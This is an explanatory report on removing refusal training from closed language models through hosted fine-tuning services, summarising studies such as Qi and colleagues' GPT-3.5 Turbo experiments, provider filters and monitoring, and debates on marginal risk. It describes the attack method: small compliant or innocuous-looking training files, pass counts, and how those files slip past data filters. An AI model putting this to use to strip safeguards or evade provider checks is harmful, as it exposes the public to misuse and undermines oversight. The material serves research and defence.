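# Removing safeguards from closed AI models through fine-tuning APIs

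## How hosted fine-tuning works and which safeguards it can change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Some companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means that they don't publish the weights and others can use the models only through a service. Before release, the companies also give their models refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests.

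Companies sell hosted fine-tuning as a way for customers to customise a closed model. The customer supplies data, and the provider trains the model further on that data and keeps the resulting weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this process can also remove safeguards. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported the same result for newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

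Removing safeguards through fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the change persists across conversations. A prompt jailbreak is a prompt that makes an unchanged model answer a request it would normally refuse, so it has to work again in each conversation. Murphy and colleagues point out that a provider could therefore solve prompt jailbreaks completely and still be vulnerable to safeguard removal through fine-tuning.

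### What the customer sends and what comes back

OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes four steps: build a dataset, upload it, start a training job, and evaluate the result. Each training example is a short conversation, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), a user message, and the answer the customer wants the model to give. The file must hold at least 10 examples. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones and reports improvements with 50 to 100, so the service can change a model's behaviour with very little data.

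The provider trains the model on its own machines, and neither the original nor the altered weights leave the provider. The customer gets a private endpoint, in practice a model name that only that customer can send requests to, and uses it like the original model. The provider also controls the training procedure. When Qi and colleagues ran their jobs in 2023, the only setting they could choose was the number of epochs, or passes through the training file.

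Price was never much of an obstacle to fine-tuning. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning listed a price of $8 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gave the example of a 100,000-token file that costs $2.40 for three passes. A year later, OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens for the stronger GPT-4o, about three times as much, according to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

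### The training objective

Qi and colleagues write the training file as m examples, each with a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Fine-tuning then looks for the change in weights Δθ that solves

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the model's starting weights, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer after receiving the system prompt and the user message. −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 6.9 when p is 0.001. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so −log p is a sum with one term per token. Training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this sum.

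OpenAI gives the example of a business that wants its model always to reply in German when prompted to use that language. A model that sometimes slips back into English gives the German answers in the training file a lower probability than it could, and training raises that probability. The model already knew German, but training makes it use German more reliably, even for questions that aren't in the file. Other customers train models to use a particular tone or format, or to be brief. OpenAI reported that early testers shortened their prompts by up to 90 per cent by training the instructions into the model.

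The same mathematics applies when the training file teaches compliance instead of German. After refusal training, a model gives a helpful answer to a harmful request a low probability and a refusal a high one. If the target answers in the file comply, the training loss starts high, and the procedure lowers it by making compliance more likely. The loss has no term for what an answer is about or for how the model behaves on anything outside the file. The model therefore keeps its earlier refusals only to the extent that the update happens to leave them unchanged. A small file can have a wide effect because a few dozen examples, though far too few to teach a model chemistry or programming, can be enough to change whether it uses what it already knows.

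The same gap in the objective means that a customer can weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier training when it learns something new. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since data that make a model more helpful may also make it less likely to refuse.

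This is the standard objective as outside researchers write it. The provider runs the job and could add a term that favours the old behaviour, either by mixing its own refusal examples into every customer's data or by penalising large departures from the original weights. The formula describes the effect of the customer's data without such steps.

OpenAI has also offered training methods that need no fixed target answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a procedure that scores answers (OpenAI, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*). The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The customer still decides what counts as a good answer. OpenAI lists accuracy, style and safety among the criteria a grader can encode.

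### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights. Companies mostly do it by instruction tuning, which trains the model on example instructions and good responses, and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model. Both methods change the same weights that Δθ changes. Ordinarily, no separate set of weights is reserved for safety that a fine-tuning job could leave untouched.

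The other safeguards are outside the weights, and a provider can apply them at several points in a fine-tuned model's life. The training-data filter automatically checks the uploaded examples before training. From the start of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning, OpenAI ran customers' data through its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. The post-training safety test checks the finished model. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and hate. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed.

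Other safeguards operate while the model is in use. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that examine requests and answers. Account monitoring looks for patterns of abuse, and terms of use give the provider grounds to close an account. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it said it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored usage. According to two June 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers can request moderation scores for both the input and the output of a call, and a dashboard lists blocked requests by the identifier of the end user.

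A customer's training job changes the weights of one model. It cannot change the provider's classifiers, which have their own weights, or the contractual terms of use. If a fine-tuned model writes a forbidden answer, the answer still passes through any output classifier the provider runs, and the provider can still cut off access to the model by closing the customer's account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately faces none of these obstacles except the licence.

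But once fine-tuning removes a model's refusal training, classifiers have to catch all harmful requests, including the many that the model would have refused by itself. Providers' checks are imperfect, to a degree that varies by provider and year. The system prompt is also outside the weights, but the customer writes it for a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't protect the provider against that customer.

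Researchers test a fine-tuned closed model through the provider's service, so their results depend on both the altered weights and whatever checks the provider was running outside the model at the time. A harmful answer shows that neither the model nor these checks blocked it. If no harmful answer comes back, it can be hard for researchers to tell whether the model or the checks prevented it.

### How the studies measure harmfulness

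Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the lists of prohibited uses in Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. They put each instruction to the model under test. They then gave GPT-4 the policy, the instruction, the model's answer and a rubric, and had it rate the answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

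Two models can have the same harmfulness score but different harmfulness rates. Suppose one model refuses half of the instructions outright (rating 1) and fully carries out the other half (rating 5). Its score is 3 and its rate is 50 per cent. A second model that gives every instruction a vague, partial answer (rating 3) also has a score of 3, but its rate is zero. The first model is much worse if the concern is misuse, so the rate is usually more informative.

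Neither figure measures whether an answer is correct. The judge assesses whether the text breaks the policy, and instructions that would fail in practice can break it as thoroughly as ones that would work. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters, which tests whether the judge applies the rubric as people would, but not whether anyone could use the answers.

The evaluation also has smaller limits. It weights all 330 instructions equally, so a model that is dangerous in only one category can still look safe on average. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the evaluation records only one answer per instruction, while a determined user could ask the same thing many times.

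StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Murphy and colleagues use, takes the quality of answers into account because compliance alone can mislead. In evaluations of prompt jailbreaks that they cite, the jailbreaks that made models more willing to answer typically also made the answers worse. The benchmark has 60 prompts in six categories of harm. A judge model, in their case GPT-4o mini, records whether the tested model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale. The StrongREJECT score combines these into a number from 0, for a useless answer, to 1, for a maximally useful one.

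Even so, "convincing" describes how an answer reads. A fluent, detailed procedure with a fatal error in the middle could score close to 1, particularly when the judge is a small model that cannot try the procedure. Murphy and colleagues describe StrongREJECT's agreement with human evaluators as state of the art. This is reassuring about the judge, but it has the same limit as the comparison by Qi and colleagues, because people can also misjudge technical answers. To find out whether a model's help is real, researchers need questions with known answers or experts who check the work. An average StrongREJECT score is also ambiguous, like a harmfulness score, because 0.5 may mean excellent answers to half of the prompts or mediocre answers to all of them.

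The scales cannot be converted into one another because their prompts, judges and rubrics differ. For example, a harmfulness rate of 50 per cent is not equivalent to a StrongREJECT score of 0.5. Within one study, results are best judged by how much the model's score changed after fine-tuning, since no model refuses every harmful request to begin with.

### Which closed models customers could fine-tune

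OpenAI already had a fine-tuning service for its older GPT-3 models when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo, the earliest model in the table below, to fine-tuning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023) reported the launch on 22 August 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) confirmed the month and reported that, by April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service.

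OpenAI never opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public in a comparable way. The software company E2B (2023) reported in early November that OpenAI was inviting active fine-tuning users to apply for experimental access, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* also describes an experimental programme. GPT-4o fine-tuning began in the same programme, but OpenAI later opened it to every developer on a paid plan. Sharma announced in *Fine-tuning updates*, on OpenAI's developer forum, that reinforcement fine-tuning of the reasoning model o4-mini was for organisations that had verified their identity. o4-mini was the first OpenAI reasoning model that customers could fine-tune.

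| Model | Opened to customers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 August 2023 | Self-serve |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | By application, experimental |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 July 2024 | Self-serve |
| GPT-4o | 20 August 2024 | Self-serve, all paid plans |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | Self-serve |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7 May 2025 | Self-serve |
| o4-mini | 7 May 2025 | Verified organisations, reinforcement fine-tuning only |
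| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | By 2025 | Google's Vertex AI |
| Claude 3 Haiku | By 2025 | Amazon Bedrock |

The dates from July 2024 onwards for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's changelog. For Gemini and Claude, the table gives the year of the study in which Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned them, so fine-tuning may have been available earlier. Vertex AI and Bedrock are the cloud platforms on which Google and Amazon rent out models. Amazon, rather than Claude's developer Anthropic, therefore runs the fine-tuning service for Claude.

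OpenAI's guide lists only the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, although the company had released GPT-5.6 by July 2026. OpenAI is also winding down the self-serve service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

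## Three views of what the demonstrations show

Published demonstrations leave little doubt that customers can remove refusals through hosted fine-tuning, but researchers and companies disagree about how much this matters. Some researchers judge a fine-tunable model as if its developer had released it without safeguards. Providers rely on a series of checks to limit the risk, and other researchers are trying to improve those checks. A third view is that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so hosted fine-tuning adds little harm.

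The camps overlap. Peter Henderson of Princeton University co-wrote the original GPT-3.5 Turbo study and a policy brief that treats closed and open-weight models as nearly alike in risk. He also co-wrote the paper that set out the framework needed to show that the added harm is small.

### The evil twin

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, has described the worst case most starkly. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy and colleagues argue that a company that deploys a fine-tunable model in effect also deploys its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards.

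Murphy and colleagues base their argument on the difference between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Removing a model's refusals need not damage its knowledge of chemistry or programming. Once the refusals are gone, only the model's ability limits the harm it can help with, so a developer cannot defend a release by citing the model's refusals. Murphy and colleagues want companies to write formal assurance cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough. Each case would have to show that nobody could use the model to cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed, which they call likely.

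They don't expect the provider's checks to prevent this, because an attacker needs only one attack that gets through. Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals survive further training, but according to Murphy and colleagues, nobody has yet proven any of them robust.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier post from the same institute, turned the idea into a procedure called evil twin evaluation. Developers would test a model both before and after adding safety measures, and would include fine-tuning among the attacks. Risk assessors would then assume that the model helps with any request as well as it can. Suppose two models refuse every question about dangerous pathogens, but one has little knowledge of them and the other has a great deal. A test that counts refusals would give both models the same perfect score, while evil twin evaluation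 would distinguish them by measuring how much each could help without its refusals.

The demonstrations would be useful even if few attackers ever opened a fine-tuning account. The post warns of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels protected. A company that sees its model only refuse harmful requests may underestimate what the model can do and release a model it would otherwise have held back.

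In January 2024, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a related argument in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if their provider excludes high-risk uses, assesses the potential for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues reply that customisation is fundamentally at odds with the guardrails inside the model. A provider that sells customisation therefore weakens its own case that the model is not high-risk.

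The brief is inconsistent about how closely the risks of closed models match those of open-weight models. According to one passage, hosted fine-tuning brings closed models "closer" to open ones in risk. According to another, customers can modify most closed models just as they can open ones, "resulting in the same risks". The first claim is easier to defend, because the provider of a closed model can still inspect the training file, screen the answers and shut the model down. Henderson and colleagues themselves acknowledge that closed models may be better suited to future safeguards. They add that such safeguards could reduce privacy, for instance if companies automatically inspect all their customers' data.

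They also worry about customers who mean no harm, such as one who builds an educational app for schools without realising that fine-tuning has removed safety measures. They want customers to be warned of this risk, and they want companies to share their safety tools so that customers can restore the protection. They advise policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether a model is open or closed.

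The phrase "evil twin" implies both that the model is able to do harm and that people can access that ability. The claim about access is weaker, because a closed model's twin is still behind whatever filters the provider has installed. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues concede that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used on closed models, and they criticise developers for not having one. They also maintain that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks. Their conclusion therefore follows only if a guarantee of safety is the right standard.

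### Checks in layers

Providers do not guarantee that fine-tuned models will be safe. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on OpenAI models that Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud. The first filters the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the filter finds material above a set severity. The second simulates conversations with the model after training, and the customer cannot deploy the model if the rate of harmful answers is higher than Microsoft considers acceptable.

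Customers cannot change these thresholds, whatever settings they choose for their own content filters. Microsoft also says it runs the evaluations in private workspaces and keeps only the final verdict, which partly addresses the Stanford brief's concern about privacy.

OpenAI's test in 13 categories has the same purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company also classifies requests by risk once a model is in use, starting with GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual end user. It currently applies such restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

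Such penalties are useful against someone who needs many answers over a long period. But OpenAI describes them for GPT-5 and later models, while the models in its supervised fine-tuning guide belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models but doesn't say whether it classifies requests to them in the same way.

Anthropic made the boldest claim when fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku opened in preview. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), it told customers that its technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". The announcement does not explain how the technique does this or report any measurements. FAR.AI later included the same model in its attacks.

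None of the three companies explains why its safeguards, taken together, are enough. The usual reasoning behind layered security is that an attack has to get past every layer. If a training-data filter and a post-training test each missed 30 per cent of harmful jobs, only 9 per cent would get through both. This assumes that the jobs the filter misses are no harder for the test to catch than other harmful jobs. An attacker who plans for both checks can make that assumption false, so layers help most when they examine different things.

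Researchers who work on defences offer more of an argument, much of it based on the provider's control and responsibility. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a safer training method, assumes that the provider fully controls fine-tuning. The provider can therefore change the training itself as well as accept or reject a customer's file. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes another defence, argues that providers also have a motive to act, because the altered model stays on their infrastructure and they are fully responsible for its safety and may be legally liable for harmful outputs.

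The provider also has more information than anyone else. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an auditor, a second language model with access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The paper wants this access because a filter that reads training examples one at a time can miss harm, and standard questions may not trigger a model's harmful behaviour. The auditor can look for signs of harm in the data, test the models for it, and score the job's risk from 0 to 10 before the customer can use the result. In the paper's evaluation, the best version caught 56.2 per cent of harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones.

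Existing defences had failed to stop the harmful jobs in that evaluation, so the figure estimates what another layer could add. This supports the case for layering, although the auditor still missed more than two in five of those jobs. Lowering the threshold for suspicion would catch more attacks but flag more honest customers. Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate means 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless jobs, and OpenAI's customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. Egler and colleagues left monitoring of models in use to future work, and a system that included it might do better than their auditor alone.

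*CANARY* (2026), a preprint, proposes examining the altered model's hidden states, the numbers a network computes between its input and output, on the theory that harmful training leaves a trace in them before harmful text appears. Only the provider of a closed model can examine its hidden states.

These detection papers start with the weaknesses of existing checks and argue that a provider could do considerably better. They don't call the present risk acceptable.

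### Little added harm

Another way to judge the demonstrations is by marginal risk, the extra risk a technology brings compared with what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing it. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, establishes the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence of added risk. The assessor next considers how easily new defences could meet that added risk, and finally states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

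Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the added risk of open models low for automated tools that find security holes in software. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier to produce. They were writing in February 2024 and expected the risk to change as models improved.

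The paper is about open-weight models, and it doesn't call hosted fine-tuning low-risk. Kapoor and colleagues even cite the study of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a reason not to assume that closed releases are safer. To extend their framework to hosted fine-tuning, an assessor would have to estimate, for a given threat and attacker:

added harm = harm possible with the fine-tuned closed model − harm possible with the best alternative

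The alternatives would include web search, a prompt jailbreak of the same model, and an open-weight model without refusals. Kapoor and colleagues didn't make this estimate.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar come closest to arguing that the demonstrations matter little. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, they argue that refusal training and related methods protect ordinary users from accidental harm and make casual misuse harder, but were never a workable defence against people who can write code or have even a small budget. A government can train its own model, they point out, and a scammer can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight model or use one that somebody has already altered.

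The essay mentions in passing that attackers can apparently fine-tune closed models in the same way. Narayanan and colleagues see this as one more reason to prepare for a world in which models without refusals exist. They would defend the places that attackers target, such as social media and software code. On this reasoning, a successful attack on GPT-4o defeats a safeguard that nobody should have relied on against a determined attacker.

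FAR.AI also does not trust refusals to stop determined attackers. It concludes that developers must show that a model is harmless without refusals, while Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the defence has to happen elsewhere. Their argument is strongest for disinformation and scams, for which they consider existing open-weight models more than sufficient, and weaker where an attacker needs an ability those models lack. They value refusal training as protection against accidents, so their argument does not reassure the customer with the school app, who may lose that protection.

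Three further facts could support the view that the added harm is small, but the people who report them don't draw that conclusion.

Narayanan and colleagues accept that users can already jailbreak chatbots deliberately with prompts, but they don't argue that this makes fine-tuning redundant. Murphy and colleagues argue that it does not, because prompts that make a model more compliant typically make its answers worse.

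The models that customers can fine-tune are also not the providers' strongest. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) calls Haiku Anthropic's "most compact model", and Anthropic presents it as a cheaper replacement for its larger models, Sonnet and Opus. OpenAI's guide likewise stops at GPT-4.1. A weaker model is still weaker after its safeguards are removed, but neither AWS nor Anthropic infers from this that the risk is small. Anthropic's assurance about Haiku concerns its training technique, not its size. The difference in capability will also last only as long as providers keep their stronger models off their fine-tuning services.

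Finally, a compliant model may still be incompetent. Murphy and colleagues write that if every attacked model is fully willing to help, the key question becomes how capable it is, and they acknowledge that their tests don't settle this. Capability is hard to test because researchers cannot try out serious crimes, and a public benchmark of difficult harmful tasks could teach people how to carry them out. *Illusory Safety* describes the evidence of real harm as mixed, because people also cause the same kinds of harm without AI. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless call for precaution, since they expect models to become more capable and institutions to respond too slowly.

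The choice of baseline can also distort the result. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, including in closed models. People who argue that hosted fine-tuning adds little harm make the reverse comparison, with open-weight models. If the defenders of each kind of model point to the other kind, both can look harmless while the overall danger grows. A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any language model, would avoid this. The framework also reports that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically with such baselines. Without that comparison, it is plausible but not established that hosted fine-tuning adds little harm.

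### Where the views part

The evil twin argument holds only if fine-tuning produces a model that answers nearly every harmful request about as well as the original could have. If the model still refuses some requests, or if training damages it, it is less useful than the name implies, and a prompt jailbreak or an open-weight model may serve an attacker equally well. Tests of general knowledge help show whether the model has kept its abilities, but tests of the dangerous ability itself would be better evidence.

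Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning only uncovers what was already in the model. Henderson and colleagues write that it adds no new undesirable behaviours and reveals existing ones by removing the guardrails. Egler and colleagues cite later work in which fine-tuning introduced misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. If fine-tuning can do that, a customer could get a model that causes harm nobody asked for. Comparing the model's answers with those from web search or a prompt jailbreak would miss this kind of harm, and a safety test built around forbidden requests might miss it too.

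The dispute about checks is partly about facts and partly about standards. A system that stops nine in ten attempts at fraud is useful, but the same rate may be unacceptable for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. How much protection a detection rate gives also depends on what the provider does after it catches an attempt. If a provider catches 90 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after the first detection and the attacker cannot open another, the chance falls to 10 per cent, because the first attempt has to go undetected.

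Kapoor and colleagues list five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run them locally, the developer's inability to withdraw them, and its inability to monitor their use. Hosted fine-tuning gives customers some of this customisability, but the provider can still withdraw the model and monitor its use. How much safety this advantage over open weights provides depends on whether the provider notices misuse and acts on it.

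## GPT-3.5 Turbo in October 2023: ten examples and twenty cents

On 5 October 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues posted what appears to be the first public demonstration of safeguard removal through a hosted service. The seven researchers came from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, and they shared their results with OpenAI before publishing. They trained the model on openly harmful examples, on examples with no openly harmful content, and on ordinary data that customers might use. All three kinds of data weakened its refusals, but by very different amounts.

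### What the attacker controls

Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who, like any other customer, controls only the training file and the number of passes through it. They consider only attacks meant to remove the model's safeguards.

Because these assumptions are weak, the results apply widely. A provider can protect its weights from theft and its offices from break-ins, but it can't offer fine-tuning without letting customers upload data.

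A system prompt can change how often a model refuses, so the researchers gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same system prompt in each comparison, and any difference then came from the training. The system prompts differed between datasets, which is why the starting rates in the table below range from 0 to 5.5 per cent. The researchers also checked that the harmful training data did not overlap with the 330 test instructions, so a model that had only memorised its training file would still have refused them.

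| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Passes | Harmfulness rate, before → after | Harmfulness score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 1.13 → 4.75 |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 1.13 → 4.71 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 1.13 → 4.82 |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 1.00 → 4.67 |
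| Alpaca, about 50,000 ordinary examples | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 |
| Dolly, about 14,600 ordinary examples | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 |

### Openly harmful data

The openly harmful files paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Before training, 6 of the model's answers to the 330 test instructions received the judge's top rating of 5. After training on 10 examples, 293 did. OpenAI's training-data filter did not stop the job.

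Qi and colleagues put the cost of the 10-example job at less than $0.20, which is consistent with OpenAI's launch price. At that price, 20 cents bought 25,000 training tokens. Over five passes through 10 examples, that allows 500 tokens per example, enough for a request and an answer of a few paragraphs. Using the altered model soon cost more than training it. At the launch price for output, 330 answers of 300 tokens each would have cost about $1.60.

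More data made little difference. The judge gave its top rating to 293 answers after training on 10 examples, 287 after 50 and 303 after 100. An attacker therefore doesn't need a large dataset. OpenAI's current guide requires at least 10 examples, so limiting how much data customers upload would not solve the problem. Even if a filter deleted nine in ten of the harmful examples from a larger file, training on the rest might still remove the safeguards.

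The flat curve is also evidence that the model was not learning harmful behaviour one subject at a time. It complied with many kinds of request that it had never seen in training. Had it been learning by subject, 10 examples could hardly have covered 11 categories of harm, and 100 should have done much better. Henderson and colleagues argue from this result that fine-tuning removes guardrails and adds no new behaviour. Qi and colleagues conclude that refusal training of the kind then in use makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They contrast the thousands or millions of examples that companies use for safety training with the 100 or fewer in their own files.

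The flatness calls for some caution, because a rate of 88.8 per cent leaves little room to rise and the experiment does not show what happens below 10 examples. The curve also depends on the measure. On a cruder check, which counts the answers that contain no stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", the rate rose from 77.0 per cent after 10 examples to 80.0 after 50 and 90.9 after 100.

The two measures disagree most at 10 examples, where the judge gave 293 top ratings but only 254 answers were free of refusal phrases. So at least 39 answers received a 5 despite containing such a phrase. The paper includes an answer of this kind, in which the model gives instructions for attacking a website and then adds that such attacks are illegal and unethical. With 10 examples, the model may have stopped refusing but kept more of its tendency to add warnings.

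The researchers also tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Fine-tuning on 10 examples raised its harmfulness rate from 0.3 to 50.0 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 80.0 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore no more resistant than the open model.

### Ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them

To test whether a better training-data filter would solve the problem, Qi and colleagues wrote a second file of 10 examples with no openly harmful content. None of the filters they tried flagged it. Ten passes of fine-tuning on it raised the harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent, almost as high as with the openly harmful files.

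The number of passes mattered much more for this file than for the file of 100 openly harmful examples, where the researchers found it made little difference. The rate was 7.3 per cent after three passes and 49.1 per cent after five. This file may push the model towards compliance less directly, so that training needs longer to have the same effect. The original model, tested with the same system prompt, had the lowest possible average score, 1.00, so the prompt alone did not remove the refusals.

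This changes what a provider has to look for, because the harm a training file can do appears in the trained model and can't always be detected in the file's text. Qi and colleagues expected a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and the people who write filters.

### Ordinary data

The remaining experiments concern customers with no harmful intent. Alpaca is a public dataset of about 52,000 instructions and answers that researchers generated with an older OpenAI model. Dolly contains about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Both cover everyday tasks, and developers commonly use them to make models better at following instructions.

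A single pass through Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and a pass through Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent. These models still refused far more often than the ones trained on harmful data, so a casual tester might well see a refusal and conclude that the safeguards were intact, even though the model complied fully with about a quarter to a third of the harmful instructions.

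Qi and colleagues first removed examples related to safety from both datasets, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to simulate a customer who takes no deliberate precautions. The unmodified datasets might have done less damage, since some of the deleted examples probably showed a model declining a request. But a company that trains a model on product descriptions or support tickets is unlikely to have any refusals in its data. That data would also be much narrower than Alpaca, and the experiments don't show whether narrow data weaken refusals as much.

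Training settings also affect safety. The researchers could choose them on Llama-2-7b-Chat, where training on Alpaca with the official settings led to a harmful response rate of 16.1 per cent. More aggressive settings raised it to as much as 46.4 per cent. A provider that sets these values itself can prevent some of this damage.

Safeguards weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every ordinary dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the original training text was skewed. If the gap is in the safety training, developers could close some of it before they release a model.

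Qi and colleagues point out that if a customer's fine-tuning accidentally removes a safeguard, this may break the causal link between the model's creator and any resulting harm. They doubt that anyone would be liable under the law as it stood. They therefore advise a company that builds a tutoring app to invest as much in safety as the original developer did, which seems a lot to ask of a small firm that bought fine-tuning to save effort.

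### Forgetting or too much helpfulness

The answers in the openly harmful files comply with harmful requests, so training on them makes the model more likely to comply. It is less clear why training on Alpaca and Dolly also weakens the safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as explanations, but they don't test either.

If forgetting is the cause, refusals fade because the new data doesn't reinforce them, and almost any large update could weaken them. Tests of general ability lend this some support. On MT-Bench, which uses a judge model to rate answers to general questions from 1 to 10, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00. It scored 6.68 after training on Alpaca and 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. So training on Alpaca weakened the model's general ability as well as its refusals. Qi and colleagues found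 this unsurprising, because OpenAI had already tuned the model with high-quality data and human feedback, and another general dataset was likely to make it worse.

The harmfulness rate fell with more passes through Alpaca, from 31.8 per cent after one pass to 27.3 after three and 23.0 after five. If forgetting were the cause, the rate should have risen. The paper's likely explanation is overfitting, in which a model fits its training file so closely that it gets worse at other things. The quality of the harmful answers would also drop, so fewer would earn a 5. Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, because the share of answers without a refusal phrase also fell, from 44.5 to 37.3 per cent, and that measure doesn't depend on quality.

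The other possible explanation is the content of the data. Almost every example in the two datasets shows an assistant doing what someone asked, especially after the researchers removed the safety-related examples. A model could learn from this to comply with requests in general, including harmful ones. If so, data that don't reward compliance, such as examples that only sort documents into categories, should do less harm than Alpaca.

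An experiment could distinguish the two mechanisms by training on files of equal size that differ in how much they reward compliance, though both mechanisms may operate at once. If rewarding compliance is the problem, a provider could warn only the customers whose data are most likely to cause it, but every customer needs the warning if any large update can erode refusals.

### Mixing safety examples back in

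Qi and colleagues also tried adding safety examples from earlier research to the training file. Each example pairs a harmful instruction with a refusal.

Adding 10 safety examples to a file of 100 openly harmful ones lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 72.1 per cent. Adding 50 lowered it to 26.4 per cent, and adding 100 lowered it only slightly further, to 23.0 per cent. With 100, the judge still gave the top harmfulness rating to about 76 of the 330 answers, compared with 6 for the original model. Adding 10 safety examples to the 10 examples without openly harmful content lowered the rate from 87.3 to 13.0 per cent.

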